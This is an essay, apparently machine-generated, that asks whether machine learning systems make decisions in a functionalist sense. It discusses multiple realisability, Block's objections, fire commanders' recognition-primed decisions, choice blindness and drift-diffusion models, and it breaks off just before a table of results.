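# Multiple realisability and whether machine learning systems make decisions

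## Functionalism, multiple realisability and three senses of "decision"

Functionalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind. These views hold that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a decision because of its causal role, which consists of what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism contrasts this role with the state's "internal constitution", which does not determine what kind of mental state it is. Functionalists usually also accept multiple realisability, the claim that different physical kinds can realise the same mental kind. If this is right, a creature without a human brain, or without any brain, might share some of our mental states.

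Both theses bear on machine learning systems, computer programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. People routinely say that such systems decide who gets a loan or which chess move to play. A functionalist cannot dismiss these claims merely because the systems run on silicon. Whether the claims are true depends on which role the word "decision" refers to and whether any of these systems fills it.

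### Role and realiser

A mousetrap is an everyday example of a functional kind, a kind that people define by what its members do. One model snaps a sprung bar across the mouse, another holds it on a sheet of glue, and a third drops a door behind it. The three need not share any part or material. Each is a mousetrap because a free mouse goes in and a caught mouse results. That pattern of causes and effects is the functional role, and the bar, glue or door that fills the role in a given trap is the realiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts that the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor used mousetraps and valve lifters in 1972 to show that it is ordinary for functional kinds to have many physical forms.

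Mental kinds are more complex than mousetraps, because their roles involve other mental states. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, a desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured part. On the functionalist account, pain is whatever inner state has these causes and effects. The reference to other inner states distinguishes functionalism from behaviourism, the older doctrine that a mental state is just a disposition to act in certain ways in given circumstances. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) repeats the standard objection to behaviourism, that a person can want something without being disposed to do what would get it, since she may not know that it would. For a functionalist, two systems may respond alike to every input and yet only one may have a given desire, because their intermediate states differ.

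### Putnam on pain and Fodor on money

Multiple realisability entered the philosophy of mind as an argument against the mind-brain identity theory, which held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) argued that if the theory is true of pain, there must be a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. As a matter of natural law, any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to be in that state too. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since octopus and mammal eyes evolved from different kinds of cells into almost identical structures, and the physical basis of pain might have converged in the same way. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if even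 one psychological predicate, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has different physical correlates in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a predicate. An identity theorist could still count "mammal state or octopus state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

Putnam's own hypothesis was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, which he described using a modified Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract computer whose behaviour is fully determined by a table that gives an output and a next state for each combination of internal state and input. Putnam made the table probabilistic and added sensory inputs and motor outputs. The table specifies internal states only by their place in the pattern of transitions, so it leaves open what they are made of. On this hypothesis, an organism is capable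 of pain if a table of the right sort is true of it, and it is in pain when its inputs fall within a certain subset, roughly the signals from its damage sensors. Such a table must include something like an ordering of preferences and something like a capacity to learn from experience. Putnam also stipulated that no organism capable of pain divides into parts that each have a table of this sort, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism capable of pain.

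He conceded in passing that everything is an automaton of this general type under some description. It is therefore trivial that a program has states, inputs and outputs, and that some table is true of it. The substantive claim about a machine is that its table is of the particular sort that pain, or deciding, requires.

Putnam also distinguished how people recognise a state from what the state is. Observers judge from an animal's behaviour that it is in pain, just as they judge that a stove is hot without measuring the energy of its molecules. This does not make pain a kind of behaviour, any more than it makes heat a feeling in the hand. The theory requires the inner state to explain the signs that observers rely on. Similarly, someone's pause, choice and later refusal to reopen the matter are evidence of a decision, and the functionalist's claim is about the inner state that explains them.

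Where Putnam had argued from animals, Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued from the sciences themselves. His target was the doctrine that every science reduces to physics. Suppose that psychology or economics contains a law to the effect that S1 situations bring about S2 situations. To reduce it, Fodor explained, one needs a physical law and two "bridge laws" that pair the terms of the higher science with terms of physics:

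- the law to be reduced: S1x → S2x
- the bridge laws: S1x ⇄ P1x and S2x ⇄ P2x
- the physical law: P1x → P2x

Gresham's law, the economists' generalisation that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. Fodor granted that every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a long disjunction of dissimilar events, and it would have to cover every possible exchange as well as the actual ones. Fodor thought the chance that such a disjunction names a kind that figures in the laws of physics was negligible. Economics can still generalise about monetary exchanges, because economists are not interested in any physical feature the exchanges share.

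Fodor separated two claims that philosophers had conflated. Token physicalism holds that each particular event the sciences describe is a physical event. Type physicalism holds that each property in the laws of any science is a physical property. The second claim does not follow from the first. Fodor suspected that psychology is in the same position as economics. The nervous system may achieve the same psychological end by many neurological means, and he thought it increasingly likely that psychological predicates could apply to automata to which no neurological predicates apply. He did not present these arguments as conclusive, since the world could turn out otherwise. If he was right, every decision may be a physical event without all decisions sharing a physical feature.

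David Lewis answered Putnam with a comparison to lotteries. "There is only one winning number" seems to contradict "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" until one adds that the numbers belong to different weeks. In the same way, pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, so octopus pain does not refute an identity theory qualified by species. Several later philosophers of science developed the reply by pointing out that temperature is a textbook case of successful reduction, even though it is one thing in a gas and another in a solid. The reply may well save a local version of the identity theory, but it does not exclude machines. If pain can be one state in people and another in molluscs, deciding can be one state in people and another in a computer. Other critics, whose work the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science surveys, doubt that multiple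 realisation is as common as Putnam and Fodor supposed.

### Where the description of the role comes from

Functionalists define deciding by its role, but this definition leaves open what the role is, and they have looked for a description of it in three places.

The simplest version of functionalism specifies mental states with a machine table, which Block illustrates with a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the state unchanged, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Calling the first state a desire for a dime and the second a desire for a nickel gives a crude picture of machine-state functionalism. Block adds that no functionalist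 thinks a Coke machine desires anything. The theory makes the analogous claim about a vastly larger table that is true of a person.

A second version, which Block attributes to Lewis among others, takes the role from common-sense psychology, the stock of platitudes about the mind that everybody knows. The technique goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One writes the platitudes out as a single theory T, which mentions mental states, inputs I and outputs O. One then replaces each mental term with a variable F and states that there are properties that fit:

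∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ T(F₁ … Fₙ, I₁ … Iₖ, O₁ … Oₘ)

In Block's toy theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the utterance "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Once the mental words are replaced, to be in pain is to be in the first of two states, where skin damage causes the first, the first causes both "ouch" and the second, and the second causes brow-wrinkling. Block notes that it would be easy to build a device with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that satisfied this definition but felt nothing. The fewer platitudes a theory contains, the more easily something can satisfy it, so a simple device could satisfy a two- or three-clause definition of deciding without deciding anything.

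The third version, which Block calls Psychofunctionalism, uses the same technique but draws T from scientific psychology. T can therefore include processes that are not part of common-sense psychology, and it can specify inputs and outputs in terms of signals inside the organism. Block counts Putnam and Fodor among the adherents of this version.

The versions of functionalism differ in what they require of a machine that decides. Suppose a program manages somebody's diary. It receives two proposed times for a meeting, scores each against the existing appointments, selects Tuesday, stops comparing, and keeps to Tuesday unless a clash appears. According to common sense, a person who has decided stops wondering what to do, takes steps towards doing it, and does not reopen the question without cause. The program does something close to all of this, so on the second version there is at least the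 start of a case that it decides. But the common-sense platitudes also tie deciding to wanting and believing, so the program would need states that fill those roles too. On the third version, the answer depends on what psychologists discover about how people decide. If people make such choices by retrieving a few similar cases from memory, and the program makes them by exhaustive calculation, then the program does not decide, even if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Machine-state functionalism in its simplest form is stricter still. It defines each state by the whole machine table, so a program that shares one state with a person must share the person's entire table, including the parts that have nothing to do with diaries. Putnam's formulation is less strict, as it requires only a table of a certain kind.

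*Introduction*, Pautz and Stoljar's survey of themes in Block's philosophy, quotes a similar case, that of Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. By Block's definition, Data is a "merely superficial" match for human beings because he shares with us only the causal relations that belong to common-sense psychology. According to common-sense functionalism, this is enough for Data to have all our mental states, whereas according to scientific functionalism, nothing follows until somebody examines his machinery.

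### Roles that exclude too much or admit too much

Block's main complaint was that however functionalists define the role of a mental state, their theory will be either chauvinist or liberal. In his vocabulary, a theory is chauvinist if it implies that some things with mental states lack them, and liberal if it implies that some things without mental states have them. Functionalists had accused the identity theory of chauvinism towards creatures without brains like ours.

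To illustrate chauvinism, Block imagined Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and read our philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that human and Martian minds work as though engineers had made opposite design choices throughout. One relies on large memory where the other relies on computation, and one infers from many axioms by a few rules where the other uses few axioms and many rules. A scientific functionalism based on human psychology implies that the Martians have no beliefs or desires, which Block considered crude human prejudice. A universal psychology that covered every creature with a mind would remove the difficulty, but nobody can tell at present whether such a science is possible.

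Block illustrated liberalism by imagining that each of a billion people, the population of China at the time, receives a radio and one line of the machine table that describes you. Together they operate an artificial body, and for an hour the system is functionally equivalent to you. Block found it absurd to suppose that this system feels anything. If it does not, then having the right machine table is not enough for qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

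How far the example counts against machine decisions is less clear than its fame suggests. Block's doubt about the scientific version of functionalism concerned only qualia. He accepted that a system that matches us in its scientific psychology shares whatever states lie in psychology's domain, and he could conceive how psychology might explain believing, desiring and hoping. Deciding seems more like these than like the feel of a headache, at least if a decision need not be conscious. His objection to the common-sense version went further. He argued that if the only reason to think a system has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its underlying information processing are reasons to doubt that it has one. This principle clearly applies to machines whose makers train them to reproduce what people do.

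Describing inputs and outputs raises the same problem. If the theory describes outputs as movements of arms and legs, it excludes snakes. If it describes them as nerve impulses, it excludes anything without nerves. A functionalist could instead just number the outputs and require only that they stand in the right causal relations. Block replied that a wealthy sheikh could then take over the economy of Bolivia and rig its financial system so that flows of credit and debit mirrored the workings of his own mind. Block thought it was one of the few fixed points in the subject that the Bolivian economy has no mental states, however it is manipulated. He did not claim to have refuted functionalism, only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think that a suitable description of inputs and outputs exists.

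This difficulty arises in a mild form for machine learning systems, whose outputs are typically numbers, words or moves in a game. A functional role for deciding that required bodily movement would exclude a chess program for a bad reason, while one that required only some output would include a routine that sorts a list. Anyone who claims that a system decides must therefore explain what its inputs and outputs have to be, as well as what happens between them.

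### Selection, commitment and practical decision

The verb "decide" is used too broadly to name a single role, so it is useful to separate three senses. This is a working division for comparing cases and is not taken from an established taxonomy in the philosophy of action.

*Selection* is the weakest sense of "decision". A system selects when it determines which of several possible outputs occurs, and that output controls what happens next. Block's Coke machine selects because it releases a can after one kind of coin and waits after another. Block points out that a system's functional organisation at a given time depends on what it would have done with other inputs or in other states, as well as on what it does. A recorded announcement that plays the same words whatever happens has no other possible outputs in this sense, so it selects nothing.

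*Commitment* is a stronger sense of "decision". A system commits itself when it weighs options and ends in a state that guides its later behaviour until something leads it to revise that state. For example, a walker compares two paths on a map, takes the left one and puts the map away. Her choice guides her next few hundred steps, though a fallen tree may lead her to reconsider. The Coke machine's second state also persists and affects what the machine does with the next coin, but it is not a commitment because the machine weighed nothing before entering it.

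The strongest sense is *practical decision*, which means forming an intention to act in response to reasons for and against the options. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, gives an example from basketball. Near the end of game four of the 1987 NBA Finals, Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds on the clock. He decided not to shoot because he was a little too far from the basket and there was too much time left. Four seconds later, he took his shot from much closer in.

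This third sense follows the philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Shepherd quotes. Mele holds that to decide to do something is "to form—actively—an intention" to do it. The act is momentary and excludes whatever led up to it, including deliberation. The intention arises in the act, not afterwards. An earlier formulation, from a 1992 book, appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aspects of Agency*. It says that a person who decides "settles upon" a course of action and enters a state of being settled upon it. Being settled is close to commitment. Practical decision adds that the state is an intention and that the agent forms it by doing something, rather than merely finding herself with it. Mele's formula does not mention reasons, but the third sense includes them to rule out intentions formed for no reason. Since Mele separates deciding from deliberating, his account leaves open whether a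 decision requires prior deliberation.

Not everyone accepts that deciding is something a person does. As Shepherd explains, an intention normally guides an action by representing what the action is to achieve, as Johnson's intention to make a hook shot guided his arm. But before a decision the agent intends only to decide *what* to do, not to decide on a particular option, so her intention seems unable to guide her towards the option she chooses. Galen Strawson holds that most decisions are a kind of "rational reflex", and Wayne Wu is open to the view that they are the automatic end of a process of deliberation, which the agent does control. Shepherd himself defends the active view by appeal to the agent's skill in deliberating and the role of attention at the moment of decision. The dispute matters for machines, though its participants were not considering them. If Strawson is right, "actively"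 should be removed from the definition, and a critic can no longer object that a program's intentions, if it had any, merely happened in it. On Mele's view the critic can still object, and the defender of machine decisions has to show what would make forming an intention the program's own act.

Practical decision also belongs to practical reasoning, which is about what to do and ends in an intention or an action. Philosophers have long distinguished this from theoretical reasoning, which is about what is the case and ends in a belief. A surgeon who concludes from a scan that her patient has appendicitis has reasoned theoretically. When she then weighs the reasons for operating tonight or waiting until morning, she is engaged in practical deliberation. She could say "I've decided" at either point, and this ambiguity is a persistent source of confusion about machines. A network that labels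 the same scan "appendicitis" has produced, at most, something like the surgeon's conclusion. The label may come to select an action if some further arrangement sends the patient to theatre whenever it appears, but the network has not considered whether to operate.

Deliberation has functional requirements, which Shepherd describes without reference to neurons. Two of them come from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. First, a deliberating system must be able to combine its representations into new ones, so that if it can think of one thing as red and another as heavy, it can also think of the first as heavy. Second, it must be able to call up representations without a prompt from its surroundings. Shepherd adds that a goal must drive the process, because calling up representations at random and recombining them by chance would be involuntary mind-wandering. A functionalist can ask whether any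 program or animal meets these conditions.

### The argument that machines decide

With the terms in place, the functionalist case for machine decisions is short:

1. Deciding is a functional kind.
2. Different materials can realise the same functional kind.
3. Some machine learning system fills the role that defines deciding.
4. Therefore, that system decides.

Premise 2 is the thesis of multiple realisability, but premises 1 and 3 entail the conclusion without it. If deciding is having a state that fills a certain role, and a system has such a state, then the system decides, whatever it is made of. Premise 2 removes the objection to premise 3 that nothing made of silicon could fill the role. Anyone who accepts premise 2 but insists that only living brains decide must find a reason other than the material, or deny that deciding is a functional kind.

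Multiple realisability does not imply that any actual system fills the role. A mousetrap can be made of plastic, but to establish that a particular plastic box is a mousetrap, one has to find out whether it catches mice. Premise 3 likewise needs evidence about particular systems. Functionalists define mental states partly by their relations to other inner states, so a record of outputs is not enough. The evidence has to show which states come between input and output, and what the system would have done if the input had been different.

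A critic may prefer to attack premise 1, and one reason to do so is consciousness. Block suggests that a pain may be a composite, a felt quality that plays a certain functional role, and somebody could hold the same view of decisions. On that view, a system that had the role without the feeling would lack part of what a decision requires. Another reason is that some mental states depend on things outside the system. Block notes that a newly made, cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who remembers his bar mitzvah does not remember it, since the duplicate never had one. For reasons of this kind, he restricts functionalism to "narrow" states, those whose conditions lie in some sense within the person. If a decision to repay a debt requires that there be a debt, then even a complete description of the decider's inner workings does not fully describe that decision. Such critics can accept everything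 that engineers say about a system's internal states and still reject the conclusion.

Others accept premise 1 and reject premise 3. They agree that anything with the right organisation would make decisions, but they think the systems in question lack that organisation. This disagreement is largely empirical, and examining the systems more closely could settle it, provided both sides have the same role in mind.

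That proviso is easily broken. If "deciding" means selection, few people will dispute premise 1, and premise 3 is true of almost any working program. But the conclusion is then only that machine learning systems decide in the sense that the Coke machine does. If "deciding" means practical decision, people have reason to care about the conclusion, but both premises are disputed. An argument that establishes premise 3 by showing that a system selects, then concludes that it makes practical decisions, is invalid because "decides" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

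## People who decide without deliberating

If deliberation is part of the role that defines deciding, then a system that never deliberates makes no decisions, whatever else we learn about how it works. People are the natural test case for whether deciding requires deliberation, because they plainly make decisions and often make them too fast to weigh one course of action against another.

### Commanders at a fire

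In 1985, a team of psychologists working for the US Army set out to learn how fire officers make urgent decisions. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports their interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish, and the interviewers then went back over it along a timeline. The 32 incidents, 29 of them fires, contained 156 decision points, which the researchers defined as moments when the officer could have taken a different course. The officers estimated that they settled about 78 per cent of these in under a minute.

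At 127 of the 156 points, the officer recognised the situation as typical and did what one typically does in it, without considering anything else. At 11 points, the officer had to invent a course of action. Officers compared options at only 18 points, just under 12 per cent, and eight of those came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The researchers had expected the officers to compare just two options at a time and had thought this hypothesis radical, but it still overestimated how much the officers compared.

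Klein and colleagues drew their recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. An experienced commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof, and matches the scene to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many earlier fires. The prototype provides expectations about what will happen next and a queue of possible actions, with the most typical first. If there is time, the commander checks the first action, often by imagining how it would go. He then carries it out, modifies it, or rejects it and turns to the next. Because he considers options one at a time, without comparing them, he always has an action ready if time runs out.

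One of the incidents was a rescue from a highway overpass. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander thought first of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger everyone. He rejected it, rejected a standard rescue strap for the same reason, and failed to think of a simple way to use the strap differently. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which buckles easily from behind. He ordered one brought out less than a minute after he arrived. (The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew below.)

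Another officer acted without considering even one option. He had led his men into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, with little effect. The house was growing very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he suddenly ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The seat of the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which go together in a typical house fire.

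### Whether the commanders decided anything

The officers rarely thought they had made decisions. The researchers had started by defining decision making as choosing one option from two or more, but most officers could not name a second option. The interviewers then asked what foolish thing a novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves. A critic could say that these officers had intentions but made no decisions. For example, a driver who stops at a red light intends to stop but would hardly say she had decided to.

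Some of the 127 cases may well be like the red light. The order to leave the house is different, because the officer abandoned one plan for another, and his order governed what the whole crew did next. He certainly selected, since the crew could have stayed. If the heat and the quiet were his reasons for leaving, he also made a practical decision, since he formed an intention in response to them. As far as he could tell, he did not weigh them against the reasons for staying before making a commitment. The officer at the overpass did weigh his options, one at a time, and his choice of the belt guided the crew until it failed. It would be odd to say that only the officer at the overpass decided what to do.

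Tom James, a cognitive neuroscientist, goes further. According to Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he rejects the common assumption, shared by scientists and laypeople, that a decision is a separate stage between perception and action. In ScienceAlert's *You may think you made a decision to read this article*, he describes a robot that looks as if it makes decisions but does not, because nobody built a decision-making system into it. James has not yet tested his theoretical framework in experiments. Even if he is right about the brain, his conclusion about the robot does not follow on a functionalist view, because a process that runs through perception and movement could fill the role of deciding without a dedicated component.

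### What the interviews can support

All this evidence depends on what the officers remembered, and four of the 32 incidents had happened more than five years earlier. The researchers inferred many of the options and most of the time pressure, and they did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way. They give the number of points at which officers compared options as 18 in the results section but 16 in the discussion.

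Introspection is a deeper problem than memory. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their behaviour. Klein and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by asking the officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply why they had acted. They also probed first for comparisons between options, so an officer who wanted to please the interviewer would have reported more of them, but the officers insisted that they had made none. The researchers still treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

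The interviews also cannot rule out unconscious comparison. An officer who remembers one option may have discarded several others without being aware of them. The interviews do support the claim that experienced commanders seldom deliberate consciously.

### The regress argument

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012), reach a stronger conclusion without any interviews. They argue that people could not always deliberate before acting for a reason, even with unlimited time. The argument runs as follows:

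1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity, and people do it for reasons.
2. Suppose that, to do anything for a reason, a person must first deliberate about doing it.
3. Then she must deliberate before she deliberates, and again before that, without end.
4. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody would ever act for a reason.
5. People do act for reasons, so the supposition is false.

A commander who does stop to consider whether to pull his crew out might think about the age of the floor because it bears on the danger. But he has not first deliberated about whether to think about the floor. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some processes must enable people to think and act for reasons without being deliberative or voluntary, and that these processes produce the steps of ordinary deliberation. If so, the officer in the burning house may have responded to the heat and the quiet through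 the same sort of process that deliberation relies on.

One could deny the first premise and say that some deliberation simply starts, for no reason, and the series ends there. If the thought that starts it was a response to something that mattered, then people can respond to reasons without deliberating, as Arpaly and Schroeder claim. If it was not, then everything the person goes on to do for a reason depends on luck.

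One motive for resisting the conclusion concerns responsibility. McAninch (2015) explains that some philosophers require an agent to recognise her reasons reflectively, because otherwise the action might not be hers in the way that makes her answerable for it. Critics have raised the same regress worry against this requirement, since recognising a reason also looks like something an agent does. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* suggests that we could keep the link between agency and reasons, because a person may be able to respond to a consideration as a reason without judging that it is one. The officer would then have left because of the heat without having thought "the heat is a reason to leave". This suggestion depends on a controversial account of reasons that reduces them to something else.

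### Whether it is enough that one could have deliberated

The best reply to the regress argument is that a snap decision counts as a decision because the person could have deliberated, and would have with more time or more doubt. This fits the fire officers well. When the commanders at the pumping station had no prototype to go on, they argued for days about what to do.

Arpaly and Schroeder extend their argument to merely possible deliberation. Suppose an act is done for a reason because of some deliberation the person could have carried out. That possible deliberation would itself have to be done for reasons, so by the same account it would depend on another possible deliberation, and so on. The explanation therefore never reaches anything that responds to a reason in its own right. This is a problem even though nobody needs time to carry out the possible deliberations.

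An unused ability to deliberate also explains too little. Two officers who are equally able to deliberate might leave the same house, one because of the heat and the other because he is superstitious about the number on the door. Their shared ability cannot be what makes the heat the first officer's reason for leaving.

One can still defend a more modest version of the reply, that only beings able to deliberate make decisions, without claiming that this ability is what makes a particular act one done for a reason. This avoids the regress because a single ability can underlie any number of acts. But this version needs its own argument, and the obvious one appeals to responsibility, since an officer who can think over his orders can also answer for them.

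To meet this requirement, a machine would have to satisfy Shepherd's conditions for deliberation on at least some occasions. This ability would also have to be connected to its quick responses, so that it would withdraw a response if it found good reason against it. A separate planning program on the same computer would not be enough. A system with one fixed way of responding, never open to reconsideration, would fail however good its choices were. The fire officers' quick orders are evidence that a particular decision need not follow deliberation. But every officer could deliberate, so the orders are not evidence about whether something incapable of deliberating can decide.

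### Picking and choosing

A person who acts without deliberating may or may not have a reason for taking one option over another. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew this distinction in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). A shopper who wants tomato soup finds a row of identical tins. She has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one rather than another, so she *picks*. If she takes tomato over mushroom because she prefers it, she *chooses*. The difference doesn't depend on speed, since she may settle on tomato at once and then hesitate over which tin to take. The officer who ordered his men out chose, because what he had noticed favoured leaving over staying.

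In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared laboratory approximations of picking and choosing. Participants first rated how much they would like to support each of 50 non-profit organisations with a $1,000 donation. They then saw pairs of causes and pressed a key for the left or the right one. In some blocks, the key determined which organisation might get $1,000. In others, each organisation might get $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The money was real, but a lottery determined which choices led to a donation. The displays and finger movements were the same in both conditions.

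The 18 participants whose data the team analysed took 2.3 seconds on average over the consequential choices, which matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time. The arbitrary presses took one second and matched the ratings 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

The team mainly studied the readiness potential, a gradual build-up of negative voltage that an electrode on top of the head records before a voluntary movement. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet had found that it begins before people report having decided to move, and he interpreted it as a sign of an unconscious decision. But his participants made only arbitrary movements. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses and none that they could distinguish from zero before the consequential ones. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move one hand or the other, did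 not differ between the conditions. The team proposes that random fluctuations in brain activity drive arbitrary decisions, while the values that people attach to the options drive consequential ones.

The sample was small, and one of the six analyses did not settle whether the potential was absent before consequential choices. The researchers allow that it may only be much weaker. They also caution that they have not shown that consciousness is more involved in consequential choices. They use "deliberate" to mean reasoned, purposeful and consequential, so a deliberate choice that takes two seconds may involve no more comparison than the officer's order to leave the house.

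For a functionalist, the important difference is what a participant would have done if she had preferred the other organisation. She would probably have pressed the other key in the consequential condition, but her preference would have made little difference in the arbitrary one. An observer could not tell the two kinds of key press apart from a single press. Both are selections, but only the consequential one depends on reasons for one option over the other, as a practical decision does.

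### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how well people keep track of their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. On certain trials, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen.

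After the team excluded two people who had seen through the trick, 354 switched trials remained. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of them, or 13 per cent. Including switches that participants later claimed to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time noticed somewhat more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Participants explained choices they had not made, and independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed that they would have spotted such a switch.

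The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss such manipulations even when experimenters account for attention, engagement and social effects.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the explanations that fire officers gave for their orders, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the officers seldom compared options. The people in the face experiment gave reasons that made sense of what they seemed to have done. Officers who did the same would have reported comparing options, yet they denied it even when the interviewers pressed them.

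Choice blindness also bears on commitment. The participants chose a face, but in most of the switched trials their choice did not guide them well enough to notice, a few seconds later, that they were holding the wrong photograph. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism, and they do not doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if told to look for them. Little depended on the choice, and people do not normally expect a photograph to change in their hands.

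A fire officer has more reason to check. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses where he thought the seat of the fire was and watched for the smoke to turn white. When it was still not white after about thirty seconds, he began to doubt that he had found the right place. If his account is accurate, his quick decision guided what he did next better than many of the participants' choices guided them, even when they had unlimited time to choose. The time someone spends on a choice is therefore a poor indicator of how firmly it commits them.

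### Whether a decision has to be conscious

Çağatay (2025), in *What is a Decision*, defends a much narrower view, on which a genuine decision must be conscious and have a world-to-mind direction of fit. Direction of fit describes which of two things is supposed to match the other. A belief is wrong if it doesn't match the world, so it has a mind-to-world direction of fit. A person who intends to do something tries to make the world match the intention, so an intention has a world-to-mind direction of fit. For the surgeon with the scan, the diagnosis has the first direction and the intention to operate has the second. Çağatay classifies decision-like processes by direction of fit and by whether they are conscious, and counts only one of the four combinations as a decision.

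He also holds that the objects of decisions are ideas, not actions. On his view, a decision serves to narrow down a set of ideas that are still open possibilities for the person, in a way that leads to action. He excludes other processes because they lack essential features of decision-making, including control by the subject and a direct causal connection with her affective dispositions (roughly, her tendencies to feel one way or another about things). He concludes that many processes commonly called decisions have nothing of philosophical or scientific significance in common with genuine ones.

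The officer in the burning house is a hard case for this view. His order had the right direction of fit, since he gave it to empty the house. Whether it was conscious depends on what he had to be conscious of. He knew he was ordering everyone out, and he had noticed the heat and the quiet. But he could not say what these signs meant, and he does not seem to have had any alternative in mind.

If awareness of the order is enough, he made a decision, and the requirement of consciousness excludes few if any of the commanders. If he also had to be conscious of narrowing down the possibilities, he made no decision, and neither did the officers at most of the 127 points where a single course of action came to mind. Even by that standard, the commander at the overpass made a decision, because he consciously rejected other ideas before settling on the belt.

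Excluding the officer in the house is hard to justify, because he seems to have had both features that Çağatay finds missing from unconscious processes. Concern for his crew presumably moved him to give the order. He also controlled it, in that he could have withheld or cancelled it. Çağatay could answer that real control requires awareness of the alternatives. But the order depended on the officer's circumstances as one would expect if he controlled it. If the house had gone quiet because the water was putting out the fire, he would probably have stayed.

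How to establish that a machine decides depends on why deciding is supposed to require consciousness. Consciousness may matter only because it usually brings control and a connection with affective dispositions. In that case, a functionalist could look for those two features in a machine directly. Control would probably be easier to establish than anything that plays the part of caring about the outcome. If deciding requires consciousness for its own sake, one would first have to establish that the machine is conscious. Anyone who shares Block's doubts about the population of China will deny that a description of the machine's functional organisation could establish that.

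## Brains, bee swarms and networks that weigh evidence up to a threshold

A fire officer who remembers only one option may still have compared several without knowing it. Psychologists can describe precisely how such a comparison could work without referring to consciousness or neurons. In their account, a system adds up noisy evidence about its options and stops when the total in favour of one of them is high enough. Researchers have applied models of this kind to people, monkeys, fruit flies and honeybee swarms, and have built neural networks that work in a similar way. If different materials can realise the same decision process, this is the most likely candidate.

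### Adding up noisy evidence

Suppose that someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most of them are drifting right or left. The display gives her evidence at every moment, but stray dots and noise in her own visual system partly drown it out. According to the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in the 1970s, she keeps a running total, x, that starts at zero. Evidence for "right" raises the total and evidence for "left" lowers it. Over a very short time dt, the total changes by

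dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average strength of the evidence per unit of time, dW is a random step, and s sets how large these steps tend to be. She answers "right" if x reaches the upper threshold, +a, and "left" if it reaches the lower one, −a.

If the dots really are drifting right, v is positive, and the probability that x reaches the wrong threshold first is

1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

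The mean time that x takes to reach either threshold is

(a/v) tanh(av/s²)

Both formulas have short derivations. If leftward and rightward motion are equally likely beforehand and equally strong, a total of x makes rightward motion exp(2vx/s²) times as probable as leftward, however long the total took to build up. When x reaches a, the odds that "right" is correct are therefore exp(2av/s²) to 1, which gives the error rate. When the motion is rightward, the total rises by v per unit of time on average, so the mean decision time is the average final total divided by v. The final total is a when she is right and −a when she is wrong, so its average is a·tanh(av/s²).

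With s fixed at 1, the formulas give these results:

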